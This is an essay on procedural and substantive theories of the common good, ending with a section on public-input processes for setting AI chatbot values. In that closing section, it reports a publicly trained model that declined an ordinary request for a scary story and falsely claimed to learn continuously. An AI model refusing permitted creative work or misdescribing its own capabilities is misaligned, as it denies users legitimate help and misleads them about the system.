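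Cohen then gives two reasons why people are entitled to a hearing. Many have moral or religious convictions that require them to speak about public affairs, and an equal say publicly recognises each citizen's worth. Both reasons also apply outside politics. The conviction that leads a woman to protest against a war may also require her to pray, so anyone who lets her speak in public out of respect for that conviction has a similar reason to let her worship.

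He thinks the argument from recognition also supports equal opportunity and Rawls's difference principle, because they affirm the worth of the poorest citizens as an equal vote does. This extension is less persuasive, because a citizen with an equal vote, a good education and a decent minimum income may already have all the recognition she can reasonably ask for, even if a different tax system would give the poorest a little more.

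### An argument that nihilists can use

Cohen's conclusion is conditional, and he underlines the "if". *If* people with different moralities can agree on democratic procedures, they can also agree on some substantive values, because neither kind of agreement is more demanding than the other. He points out that three very different philosophies can accept this parity:

- Egalitarian democrats like Cohen believe that people can agree on both procedures and substantive values, despite their moral differences.
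- Communitarians fear that moral differences undermine both, and so deny that the differences are deep or hope to overcome them.
- Nihilists accept that the differences are deep and conclude that people can agree on neither.

The argument therefore rules out the middle position that moral disagreement undermines substantive values but leaves procedures intact. It does not prove that democracy rests on goods everyone should accept. Ely's critics had already drawn opposite conclusions from a similar argument. According to Dorf, some inferred that judges need not confine themselves to protecting the democratic process, while others inferred that judges should read neither substantive nor procedural values into the Constitution's open-ended phrases and should keep to what its authors originally meant.

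Someone who holds the middle position might reply that as disagreement grows, agreement on substance is bound to fail before agreement on procedure, because it requires more. Cohen answers by comparing growing disagreement to a dispute among mathematicians about which methods of proof are sound. The stricter the methods, the fewer theorems everyone will accept, but this will never leave them with theorems about even numbers and none about odd ones. The comparison is clever, but it assumes that procedure and substance are as alike as even and odd numbers, which is the point in dispute.

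The Sunday-worship case supports parity better, but only for interests so important that people will not risk them in a vote. Hardly anyone would reject democracy because the council might build a clinic instead of a library. So the case supports religious freedom much more strongly than it supports a complete theory of fair shares.

### One good in four roles

The claim that procedures "presuppose" a good can mean several things. In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, Waldron distinguishes rights that make up the democratic process, rights that its decisions need in order to be legitimate, and rights that follow from the same respect for persons that supports democracy. For the common good, it helps to separate four claims. We can illustrate them with a single good, being heard, in a town that decides matters at a public meeting.

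| Claim about being heard | What it means in the town |
|---|---|
| It is part of the procedure. | Every resident may speak for five minutes before the vote. |
| It enables the procedure. | Residents who can argue freely in cafés and the local paper come to the meeting better prepared. |
| It justifies the procedure. | The town holds meetings, and doesn't leave decisions to the mayor, because residents deserve a hearing. |
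| It limits the results. | A decision cannot serve the common good if it stops people from being heard. |

Suppose the meeting votes 60 to 40 to ban religious preaching in the market square. The preachers used their five minutes and lost. They may still campaign against the ban wherever they like, including in the square. Being heard is part of this procedure, makes it possible and justifies it, yet the ban stops the preachers from being heard on what matters most to them. A proceduralist can accept all of this without contradiction by saying that residents deserve a hearing on public decisions, that the preachers had one, and that the town owes them nothing more.

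We need a further premise to conclude that the ban is not part of the common good, for instance that the town must not deny some residents the very thing its meetings exist to serve. This premise is plausible, but it is a substantive standard, because we can apply it without knowing how the town passed the ban.

A harsher ban might damage the procedure itself. If the town forbade all political speeches, its later meetings would be worse informed, though the meeting that passed the ban would still have been fair. A proceduralist could rule out such a ban by adding that no vote may damage later votes. But that rule concerns a decision's effects rather than how the town made it, so even this modest protection for democracy is a substantive standard.

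Proceduralists promise that nobody needs a list of goods before using a fair procedure. That promise fails even if no good limits the results, because people who set up a fair vote must already value an equal say and whatever makes it possible. Their shared interest in an equal say also seems to belong to the common good before they vote on anything. A proceduralist might call an equal say an individual right rather than a shared interest, but nobody can have an equal say alone, and citizens maintain it for one another much as they maintain a court system. If this interest does belong to the common good before any vote, the common good cannot consist *only* of what fair procedures produce.

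The other claim is that whatever fair procedures produce is at least part of the common good. To refute it, a critic has to show that some substantive good limits which results count.

### From justifying a vote to limiting its results

Gutmann and Thompson connect procedure and substance through reciprocity, the principle that citizens owe one another reasons for the laws that bind them. They think citizens should deliberate before voting because they owe one another these reasons. But if a law denies some people basic liberties, citizens cannot justify it to those people, however well they deliberated. Reciprocity therefore supports deliberation but also rules out some of its results. Gutmann and Thompson treat their principles as provisional, so they can accept limits on majorities while leaving those limits open to argument.

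According to Waldron, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin holds that a person is obliged to accept a majority's decisions only if he is truly a member of the community. Having a vote is not enough to make him a member. The others must also take his interests seriously and let him decide his basic ethical convictions for himself. Dworkin later called this a partnership view of democracy. A business partner must expect to be outvoted sometimes, but someone whose colleagues treat him with contempt is not truly a partner. Whether the preaching ban binds the preachers would then depend partly on what it implies about their standing in the town. Waldron is unsure about the argument from ethical convictions, but he agrees that no majority decision could be legitimate without certain rights.

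Dworkin grants that citizens would lose some self-government if unelected experts rewrote their tax laws, even if the new laws were fairer. But he thinks democracy loses nothing when judges strike down a law that violates citizens' equal status. In *Balancing Procedures and Outcomes Within Democratic Theory*, Brettschneider disagrees. He holds that equality, autonomy and reciprocity justify both the right to vote and certain limits on what voters may do. People exercise their autonomy when they vote, so democracy loses something when judges overrule them, even if the judges are right.

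In 1967, for example, the US Supreme Court struck down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage. Brettschneider thinks democracy gained on balance, because the ban gave legal force to racism and interfered with one of the most important choices in a person's life. But he thinks it is always better if a majority protects such rights itself. By contrast, a local rule against very bright holiday lights may slightly restrict people's self-expression, but not enough to justify overruling the people who voted for it.

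His account fits the town's case better than a rule voiding any decision that conflicts with the reason for voting. The value of being heard counts against the preaching ban, but it also counts in favour of respecting the vote. But somebody has to weigh these two considerations, and residents who disagreed about the ban will probably disagree about the weighing too.

### Who decides where the limits lie?

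Waldron bases his defence of legislatures on this kind of disagreement. In *Legitimacy, not Justice*, Hickey reports Waldron's complaint that philosophers know about rival theories of justice but rarely address, in their own theories, the fact that people disagree about justice.

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) imagines a society with a well-functioning elected legislature and independent courts. Most people there care about individual and minority rights, but they disagree in good faith about what those rights require. Their disagreements extend beyond marginal cases. Two people devoted to free speech may disagree about whether the state may ban racist speech. A written bill of rights does not settle these disagreements, because each side can read its general words in its own favour. Waldron thus extends Rawls's idea of reasonable pluralism from the good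 life to justice.

Waldron argues that letting the legislature's decision stand unless it violates rights cannot help people who disagree about whether a decision violates them. In the town, some residents think the preaching ban violates religious freedom, and others think it protects passers-by from harassment. Both groups could promise to respect religious freedom and be no closer to a decision. They need a procedure that settles what to do, and reasons for using it that both sides can accept.

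Waldron divides these reasons into two kinds. Outcome-related reasons concern which procedure is likely to protect rights best. Process-related reasons concern who is entitled to decide, whatever the result. If a child misbehaves on a bus, her mother is entitled to decide whether to punish her, and another passenger is not, even if the passenger would judge better. In politics, the most familiar process-related reason is that every citizen's voice should count equally. Waldron concludes that in the society he describes, the legislature should make the final decisions about rights. Judges who disagree about rights also usually settle the matter by a simple majority vote.

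This is a strong reply to anyone who infers that judges should overrule majorities because majorities can violate rights. But Waldron assumes that some of the legislature's laws will be unjust, and doesn't believe its decisions are right because it made them. He says that people can disagree about rights even if there is a truth about them. Like Estlund, he thinks a mistaken decision can still stand. In his earlier chapter he warns democrats against "a pure proceduralist's nonchalance" about individual rights. His argument is about who should decide whether a law violates rights, which is compatible with some laws in fact violating them.

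His procedure also depends on a value, respect for persons. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, quotes him as calling majority decision "a respectful procedure" because it gives each vote equal weight.

### Does the regress hurt both sides?

People disagree about procedures too. Some residents may want the council to decide about the preaching ban, while others want a referendum or a court. Christiano objects that if resolving every disagreement requires a higher procedure, the regress never ends. Philosophers have also asked Waldron why they can't take a stand on rights despite disagreement if he can take one on procedures.

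He answers that a society has to design some procedure anyway, so it must consider the reasons for and against each option. Some of these reasons, such as fairness and participation, arise only because people disagree. He adds that Christiano has not shown that the regress is harmful.

In practice, people can often use an existing procedure to decide on a new one. A town that already has a council can use it to debate whether to hold referendums. But the town inherited that council, which may never have been approved in a fair vote. Voting also cannot always identify a fair rule. When residents of the town choosing between a library, a park and a clinic voted on which voting rule to use, each rule won when the votes were counted under it. At some point people have to judge whether a procedure is fair by a standard that did not come from a procedure.

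People who believe in substantive limits also face a regress. If the council asks whether the ban violates religious freedom, somebody has to answer, and somebody has to decide who answers. But for them the regress concerns only how a limit is applied, because in their view the ban may violate the preachers' freedom even if every authority in the town denies it.

If the common good is whatever a fair procedure produces, as proceduralists hold, then nothing settles what the common good is until something settles which procedures are fair. The regress is therefore a theoretical problem for proceduralists, while for those who believe in limits it is a practical one. The practical problem is still serious, because a council that has to vote tonight gets little help from hearing that there is a correct answer. Waldron is right that the council needs a way to act without agreeing on that answer.

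### Where a majority's authority ends

Christiano thinks the case for equal votes also limits what majorities may do with them. Citizens should obey democratic decisions because doing so publicly treats everyone as an equal. If a majority takes away some people's votes or basic liberties, it publicly treats them as inferiors. It then cannot demand their obedience in the name of equality, and its authority over them ends. He also worries about permanent minorities, who have equal votes but lose on almost every issue because the same majority always votes together.

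This limit still allows majorities to make many mistakes. A town that wastes its money on a useless river wall has not treated anyone as an inferior, so its decision is binding even though it does nothing for the common good. Christiano therefore limits authority but does not give a full test of the common good. His limit is also narrower than Blum's qualified proceduralism, which lets experts find that a fair decision fails to serve the common good merely because it doesn't work.

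Residents may still disagree about whether the preaching ban crosses Christiano's line, but some cases leave little room for dispute. For example, if the town took away the preachers' right to vote, it could hardly settle whether that was fair by holding another vote without them.

### Unequal power

Waldron's argument applies only where democratic institutions are in reasonably good order and citizens are willing to correct serious inequalities of representation. Critics of proceduralism object that actual procedures often give some people much more power than others. Suppose a property company wants the site of the town's library. It pays for leaflets and a consultant's report, and it employs a tenth of the voters. The people who use the library are mostly children, who cannot vote, and pensioners, who cannot afford a campaign. Although every adult has one vote, the company wins and the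 library closes. Calling the closure part of the common good would wrongly treat the company's power as morally legitimate.

A proceduralist can reply that the procedure was unfair, because one vote each may not be enough to meet Blum's standard of equal participation. The reply is sound, but the proceduralist then has to say how equal the terms of participation must be. Cohen mentions several possibilities. Everyone might need equal influence, or only a minimum level of influence, which public education and welfare could secure. Rawls would forbid unequal influence that comes from unequal wealth, which could require limits on campaign spending.

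A weak requirement would let the company's victory count as fair. A strong one would require the town to settle many questions about schools, incomes and property before its votes could define the common good, and residents disagree about those as much as about the library. Few existing towns would meet the strong requirement. In a town that didn't, a proceduralist could say that the closure came from an unfair vote, but not whether closing the library was good or bad for the town.

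## Can the content of the common good be stated without a procedure?

A critic who says that closing the library was bad for the town, and not merely that the vote was unfair, needs a substantive account of the common good. The critic has to specify which goods belong to the common good and, ideally, how to rank them when they conflict. The critic also has to explain how people can know this, and give those who disagree some reason to accept the account. Without such a reason, proceduralists can object that the account is paternalistic, as they do with lists of goods.

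### Finnis's basic goods

Natural law theorists hold that reason can identify what is good for people, regardless of what any authority has enacted. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), the Australian legal philosopher John Finnis listed seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, religion, and practical reasonableness, or good sense in ordering one's life. He considers all seven equally fundamental. NLNRAC's *Introduction to New Natural Law Theory*, an online guide to his school of thought, adds that the goods are incommensurable, meaning that no scale can rank them because each is good in its own way.

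In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Natural Law Theories*, Finnis says that anyone who thinks carefully about what to pursue can see that knowledge, health and harmony with others are desirable. He does not infer this from facts about human nature. A child who discovers that questions have answers can simply see that finding those answers would be worthwhile.

Finnis's reply to dissenters starts from what they already want. As the University of London's *How Not to Read John Finnis* (2014) puts it, if the basic goods are good for me, they must also be good for you. A resident who values her own education can hardly deny that education is good for her neighbour's children. This is a good argument, but it doesn't show that she should pay for their books. To show that, Finnis relies on moral principles such as the Golden Rule, which requires her to do for others what she would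 want them to do for her.

Even then, reason often leaves several options open. Road safety requires everyone to drive on the same side, but either side will do. Aquinas called the choice between such options *determinatio*, and Finnis thinks governments should normally make it through legislation. His substantive account therefore needs a procedure, although the procedure does not create the goods it serves. He also limits the authority of those who use it by requiring them to act substantially for the common good, not for one section of the population that is unfairly indifferent to the rest.

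### Is the political common good only a means?

In *Liberalism and Natural Law Theory*, Finnis (1994) calls the common good of political communities "inherently instrumental and therefore limited." In his view, governments secure justice and peace so that individuals and families can pursue the basic goods for themselves. The state may encourage virtue, but only as far as justice and peace require. This limit gives dissenters a reason to accept his account, because it leaves them free to run most of their lives.

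In *On the Transcendence of the Political Common Good*, Goyette (2013) argues that Finnis has misread Aquinas. For Goyette, a common good is a single end that many people can enjoy without using it up. An army's victory is an example, since no soldier's share in it reduces another's. A library book isn't strictly a common good, because only one person can borrow it at a time. He thinks the highest political common good is the virtuous life of the whole community, which families cannot achieve without the guidance of law.

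The philosopher Mark Murphy offers a third view, that the common good is the good of all the members taken together. He objects that the justice and peace in Finnis's view matter only because people flourish under them. Duke (2016), in *The Distinctive Common Good*, defends a view closer to Goyette's and cites the example of homesteaders who band together against attackers. One of them may have to leave his own farm undefended to hold a post that matters more to everyone. Duke thinks that anyone who leaves out this kind of sacrifice has abandoned the traditional idea of the common good.

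Murphy could ask for the same sacrifice, since it saves more farms. But if the homesteader's own farm burns down, on Murphy's view his neighbours have gained and he has lost, while on the distinctive view he still shares in the successful defence of his community. The distinctive view explains why people can be proud of such sacrifices, but it will not persuade a man who joined only to protect his farm.

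### Vermeule and the judges

Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, brought natural law into the American debate about constitutional interpretation with a 2020 article and a 2022 book, *Common Good Constitutionalism*. Unlike Ely, who left most choices about values to legislatures, Vermeule wants officials, including judges, to read the Constitution's general phrases in light of substantive moral principles. These include respect for authority and social hierarchy, solidarity within families and unions, and a willingness to "legislate morality". He expects judges to defer to lawmakers' choices among reasonable ways of applying these principles.

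Vermeule predicts that people who at first feel coerced by good laws will later thank the ruler, because the laws will have improved their desires. The prediction is a poor reason for a dissenter to accept his account, because if laws can reshape what people want, bad laws could produce gratitude too.

In *When Moral Principles Meet the Normative or Deliberative Stance of Judges*, Rodriguez-Blanco, a sympathetic critic of Vermeule, agrees with him that judges cannot avoid relying on some view of what is good. But she warns against treating principles as the starting point of their reasoning. She argues that in the tradition Vermeule wants to revive, judges work out what is valuable in particular cases, and principles sum up what they have learned. In her view, the common good is therefore "an ongoing affair of practical reason" that no theorist can set out in advance, and many different institutions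 can serve it.

If she is right, we cannot learn from Vermeule's principles what the common good contains until someone has deliberated about actual cases. She writes about judges, but town councils deliberate about cases too, so her argument does not show whose conclusion should prevail when a court and a council disagree. Waldron presses this question against anyone who wants courts to enforce limits on majorities.

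### Civic virtue and shared practices

The American political philosopher Michael Sandel criticises proceduralism on different grounds. In *Democracy's Discontent* (1996) he describes the United States as a "procedural republic", whose government tries to stay neutral between ideas of the good life and to provide a fair framework of rights. He argues that self-government requires civic virtue, which means that citizens must know about public affairs, care about the whole community and feel bound to people they did not choose. In his view, a state that refuses to favour any kind of character will not produce such citizens.

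Sandel's short list of goods consists mostly of traits and attachments. He answers dissenters by arguing that anyone who wants self-government must want what makes it possible. This argument depends partly on the empirical claim that neutral institutions erode these traits.

Liberals can accept much of this. Rawls agreed that citizens must take enough part in politics to protect their freedoms, and rejected only the further claim that political activity is central to a good life. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, explains why the difference matters to Amish citizens, who believe it is wrong for them to take part in politics. They can support everyone's right to vote, but they could not support a state that considered their lives less worthwhile. Nussbaum is answering liberals who treat personal autonomy as good for everyone, but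 her point applies equally to participation. A school can teach pupils how the council works without teaching them that the best lives are political ones.

This reply succeeds if people will keep up civic habits they regard as merely useful. Sandel doubts they will, and neither side can settle the question by argument alone.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre locates shared goods in what he calls practices, such as chess. In *After Virtue* (1981) he imagines a child who plays chess only to win sweets. She has every reason to cheat if she can get away with it. Once she cares about the skill and imagination that chess requires, she would defeat only herself by cheating. Sweets are external to chess, and the more one person has, the fewer remain for others. The goods internal to chess are shared, because a brilliant game enriches everyone who plays.

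It is plausible that people learn to recognise a practice's internal goods by taking part in it, but this gives an outsider little reason to pay for the practice. A liberal can add that a town contains many practices, from chess to choral singing, and has to divide its money fairly among people who care about different ones.

*The Theoretical Framework* (Nebel, 2022) develops a related idea with the example of a village that builds a school. Even people who cannot read help to build it. A shopkeeper then rents an empty classroom for storage and gradually fills the whole building, so the teacher has to teach outside. The villagers are angry, and their main objection is that they did not build a school to store his goods, not that each of them has lost a share of something. The residents of our town could make the same objection to the property company that wants the library's site.

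Nebel accepts that such meanings can fade. The village might become a suburb whose children go to school elsewhere. Someone would then have to judge whether the school still means what it did, and Nebel leaves such questions to political debate.

### Nussbaum's list and Sen's refusal

Nussbaum and the Indian economist Amartya Sen share a theory of value but disagree about how to apply it. Both judge how people are doing by their capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. Income is a poor guide because a wheelchair user needs more money than other people to get around equally well, and so is satisfaction, because people who have long gone without something may stop wanting it. Having a capability is also different from using it. When Gandhi fasted, he was as badly nourished as someone in a famine, but he was free to eat.

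Nussbaum asks what a life worthy of human dignity requires, and proposes ten central capabilities:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason
- affiliation with other people
- living with concern for other species
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

A society is not fully just unless it guarantees every citizen an adequate level of each. It cannot make up for neglecting one by providing more of another.

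Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, has no objection to lists as such. He helped to develop the United Nations' Human Development Index, which uses a very short one. He objects to a complete and permanent list that theorists draw up without public discussion, for several reasons:

- People need different lists for different purposes. A rough comparison of countries needs fewer items than a study of poverty.
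- Circumstances change. When India became independent in 1947, it made sense to concentrate on elementary education and basic health. Access to the internet has since become important too.
- Discussion teaches people what matters. Feminist economists drew attention to freedoms that others had barely noticed, such as freedom from fixed family roles.
- A list does not supply its own weights. Food should come first where people are starving, but shelter may matter more where they are well fed and have no protection from the weather.

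He concludes that a fixed list would deny citizens a say in what belongs on it and would overstate what theory can establish.

Nussbaum answers that praising freedom without saying which freedoms matter doesn't show a society what justice requires. Freedoms conflict. The freedom of rich people to make large campaign donations reduces the value of other people's votes, and a factory's freedom to pollute reduces its neighbours' freedom to enjoy clean air. Some freedoms are trivial. A motorcyclist might pay more for the right to ride without a helmet than many citizens would pay for the right to vote, but only the right to vote is a requirement of justice.

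Nussbaum describes a public discussion in 2001 at which Sen replied that freedom is always good in itself, although people can misuse it, as men can misuse their strength. Nussbaum thinks this fails for freedoms that are unjust by definition, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race. Her reply is convincing because an employer cannot use that freedom without discriminating, so the injustice does not depend on misuse.

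She also argues against letting each nation draw up its own list, because girls would then have no claim to education in a nation that decided against it. Sen himself has criticised deferring to preferences shaped by injustice throughout his career. Gandhi, Martin Luther King and the early feminists had good arguments for their demands long before the public accepted them.

Nussbaum and Sen are closer than this suggests. Nussbaum's list is open to revision, and she keeps it general so that legislatures and courts can decide the details. Germany, for example, may restrict speech in ways that would not suit the United States. She also denies that anyone is entitled to impose the list on other countries, except in response to grave crimes against humanity. Sen calls her list "extremely useful" for defining minimal rights. They mainly disagree about what justifies an item. Nussbaum thinks a philosophical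 argument can justify it before the public has discussed it, while Sen thinks it has to be able to survive open and informed discussion, including criticism from other countries.

This doesn't make Sen a proceduralist in Blum's sense. He accepts that a repressive government's rejection of a human right need not discredit that right, since the citizens have had no chance to discuss it openly. A single vote, even a fair one, need not settle what further discussion would support.

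*Making Capability Lists*, which sides with Nussbaum, separates political reasons for and against lists from epistemological ones. Sen's objections include both kinds. His worry that a list takes power from citizens is political, and Nussbaum can meet it by offering her list as an argument that citizens are free to reject. His worry that theorists overlook things is epistemological, and it remains even if theorists have no power. For example, a philosopher who wrote a list in 1947 would probably have left out the internet, even if she had offered the list only as an argument.

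Sen's own approach also has some content before anyone starts to deliberate. Jansson (2015), in *Sen’s Perfectionist ‘Reason To Value’*, points out that Sen treats deliberation as valuable although no deliberation has established that it is. Sen also insists that a fair process must respect standards that do not reduce to capabilities. Given equal care, women tend to live longer than men. If only equal capability to live long mattered, doctors would have a reason to give men more attention than women with the same illness. Sen rejects this as unfair to the women.

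### Closing the library

Suppose the property company has gone away, and the town will hold a fair vote on closing its library to pay for a clinic.

| Account | What it settles | What it leaves to a procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Finnis's natural law | Learning is good for every resident, so the town may not close the library on the ground that some people's learning doesn't matter. | Whether to pay for the library or the clinic, since knowledge and life are both basic goods and neither ranks above the other. |
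| Civic and communitarian views | The town loses a shared place and what residents do there, even if everyone can afford books. | Whether enough residents still care about that shared life, and how much money it deserves. |
| Nussbaum's list | Closure is unjust if it leaves anyone without an adequate chance to read and learn. | What counts as adequate, and whether a library or a school should provide it. |
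| Sen's public reasoning | Residents should ask what people will be unable to do without the library, and those affected must have a say. | Which capabilities matter most in this town now, and how to weigh them. |

Goyette and Duke would consider the effect on the town's common life as well as the factors Finnis considers, but they offer no way to measure that effect either. Vermeule's judges would probably defer to the council, because closing a library to open a clinic is a reasonable choice between two goods.

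The accounts also change what counts as evidence. The council would need to find out what children could read elsewhere, as well as count how many borrow books now. A councillor might argue that few people would miss the library because few use it, but this would not be enough, since people who grew up without books may not ask for any. Nussbaum (2014), in *Aspiration and the Capabilities List*, observes that the presence of capabilities in a society encourages people to hope for more and keeps them from settling for too little.

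Nussbaum's list can also make the choice harder. If some residents lack basic health care and others have nowhere to learn, the town may be unable to provide everyone with an adequate level of both. Nussbaum allows the town to set temporary priorities, but she would still say that whichever group has to wait suffers an injustice, which the town ought to correct when it can.

Now suppose the council offers every household a free tablet with access to more books than the library holds. If everyone can use one, Nussbaum's objection about learning no longer applies, and Finnis could accept the plan as another way to serve knowledge. A civic republican would still object that residents of different ages and incomes will no longer meet at the library. Another resident may reply that she never spoke to anyone there and would rather have the clinic. None of these accounts gives a way to weigh a meeting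 place against a clinic, so the residents will have to vote. If the library closes, those who used to meet there may be right that the town has lost something, even if the vote was fair.

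## How have AI developers asked the public about values, and what was fixed beforehand?

Companies that build AI chatbots face a version of the town's problem. A chatbot needs a general policy on how to discuss abortion or whether to write a frightening story, and its users disagree about what it should be. Chatbots run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to produce replies. Developers then train a model further so that its replies fit certain values, called its design values. Some developers have tried to choose these values through a public input process, an organised way of asking people outside the company.

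Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, ran such a process in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project. In 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, compared the views of about 1,000 people with its own rules. Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" uses language models to draft statements that people who disagree about politics might all accept, but it does not set a model's values. In each case the organisers had decided a great deal before anyone else took part.

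### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains its models with Constitutional AI, which starts from a written list of principles, the constitution. During training, one model compares two possible replies to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle on the list. The model in training then learns to produce replies like the ones picked. In its October 2023 blog post *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic acknowledged that this method gives developers an outsized role in choosing values, since its employees had written Claude's constitution. The company wanted to see what a constitution written by the public would contain.

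*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of what happened. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to represent the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not include race because of limits in the company's records. They invited only people who had discussed generative AI (systems like ChatGPT that produce text or images) with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this filter, many people had submitted nonsense.

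The filter probably excluded more people than the researchers assumed. They doubted it would bias the sample much, because a survey had found that 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But someone can have heard of ChatGPT without having talked about it in the past month.

The web page invited participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" It used a version of Polis, an open-source platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes, participants could add their own statements for others to vote on, but they could not reply to one another. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, leaving 275.

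### Multiplying approval rates

Polis does not simply count votes. Its software first sorts participants into opinion groups by finding people who vote alike. In this case it found two, with 708 and 386 members before the researchers removed invalid participants. The researchers then gave each statement *s* a score called group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s)

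The formula has one factor per group, and each factor is the estimated probability that a random member of that group agrees with the statement. A "pass" therefore lowers the score as much as a "disagree" does.

Suppose 1,000 people vote on two statements, and the software divides them into groups of 900 and 100.

| | Group of 900 | Group of 100 | Everyone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 88% agree | 8% agree | 80% agree | 0.07 |
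| Statement B | 70% agree | 70% agree | 70% agree | 0.49 |

Statement A has more supporters than B, 800 against 700, but B has a far higher product because the smaller group overwhelmingly rejects A. A statement can win four-fifths of all votes and still score close to zero, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is misleading when it describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". Huang and colleagues chose the measure partly to guard against the "tyranny of the majority".

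Neither A nor B would have entered the constitution, because the cut-off was 0.723. A statement equally popular in both groups needs about 85% support in each to reach that score. Even if one group is unanimous, more than 72% of the other must agree, so 28% of either group could keep a statement out by disagreeing or passing.

The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, then accepted the highest-scoring public statements until those also contained 95 ideas. This put the cutoff at 0.723, which they did not choose because it marks some important degree of agreement. They matched the number of ideas because they thought the training was more likely to work if the two documents were similar. If Anthropic's employees had put more ideas in their constitution, the public one would have included less popular ideas.

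The ranking of statements can also depend on how many groups the software finds. Suppose statement C has 90% support in the larger group and 60% in the smaller, while D has 74% in both. Multiplying the support rates gives D a narrow win, 0.548 to 0.540. If the software then splits the larger group in two, and each half supports C and D at the same rates as before, C scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.486 and D scores 0.74³ = 0.405. C now wins, although nobody has changed their vote. Treating every participant equally doesn't settle how many groups the organisers should recognise, just as it didn't settle which voting rule the town should use.

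Multiplying the groups' acceptance rates also protects only the minorities that the software identifies as separate groups. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people are disabled and vote like everyone else on most statements, so they make up a tenth of each group. If all of them reject a statement that everyone else accepts, it scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and enters the constitution.

### What participants agreed on

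Most statements were not very divisive (the median score was 0.70). The final public constitution had 75 principles and shared roughly half its ideas with Anthropic's. It put more weight on objectivity and accessibility for disabled people, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

Two of the statements directly concerned the common good. One was that the AI should put the collective or common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Both failed because the groups did not reach consensus on them. Yet the public constitution includes an instruction to choose the response that most encourages "the common good between humans". Participants apparently agreed that the common good matters, but not on how it ranks against liberty.

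These results don't show that the public falls into two camps, one for the common good and one for liberty, because someone who thinks that neither should always come first would have rejected both statements. Leaving both statements out did not remove the conflict, since users can still ask the model whether a city may demolish houses to build a flood barrier. Huang and colleagues say they left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model, and that choosing such trade-offs will need much more human input.

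### From principles to replies

The researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions beginning "Choose the response that". They then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The Public model used the new constitution, and the Standard model used Anthropic's.

The two models scored about the same on tests of language understanding (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful and harmless. The models differed most clearly on a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. The Public model showed less bias in all nine categories. The difference was especially large for disability, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the principle about accessibility may explain this.

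Some of the public's principles probably had effects that participants didn't intend. One principle favours the "least scary" response. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the Standard model wrote one and the Public model declined. People who voted against a scary AI may have been thinking of threats rather than fiction.

Another principle favours responses that indicate learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model replied that it learned continuously and became smarter with more data. The Standard model replied that its knowledge came from its initial training and did not change with experience. The two models had the same design, so the replies can't both be right, and honesty is also a principle in the public constitution. Participants voted on general statements without seeing any of the model's replies, so they had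 no chance to notice such problems. Huang and colleagues recommend showing people examples in future.

These are only single replies, and the researchers could not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing and testing constitutions, said that question had still not been investigated.

After the vote, the researchers made other decisions that shaped the models. Early versions answered "hey" by apologising for earlier harmful replies, so the researchers reduced the weight of the training data on harmlessness. They also trained both models on the same prompts. Anthropic calls this "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts. For example, a principle about disabled people can have little effect if hardly any prompts call for it.

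Both models were experiments. When Anthropic published the results, Claude itself relied on the constitution that the company's employees had put together.

### OpenAI's rankings

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), pilot studies with around 1,000 people had informed some changes to it by February 2025. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a more elaborate study of roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third of them lived in the United States, and all could read English.

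These participants started by judging replies rather than proposing rules. The researchers gave each of them five to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. Participants ranked four replies to each prompt in order of preference, explained their rankings and wrote criteria for judging the replies.

OpenAI compared participants' rankings with its Model Spec by having a language model rank the same replies according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

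This figure does not mean that 80% of people endorse the Model Spec, which OpenAI had not asked participants to read. If it counts how often two rankings put a pair of replies in the same order, random rankings would agree half the time. As OpenAI points out, the ranker had also learned from human preference data before it was given the Spec, so it may have agreed with participants for reasons unrelated to the Spec. Researchers could test this by giving the ranker very different rules and measuring how far agreement falls.

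OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes. In the other, a language model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. The researcher could pick up subtler points that the automated method missed, such as that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. Neither method included asking participants whether they supported the final proposals.

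OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. The company says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in the Spec's order of priority, so public input had the least influence on the rules that override all others.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short news item, reports that OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content but did not adopt proposals to allow tailored political content and erotica. According to OpenAI's own account, reviewers considered whether permissive rules could enable mass manipulation. That is a good reason for caution, because a million persuasive letters, each tailored to its reader, could distort an election even if each one alone is harmless. Participants' rankings could not reflect this danger because they had judged replies one at a time, but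 OpenAI could have described it to them and asked again.

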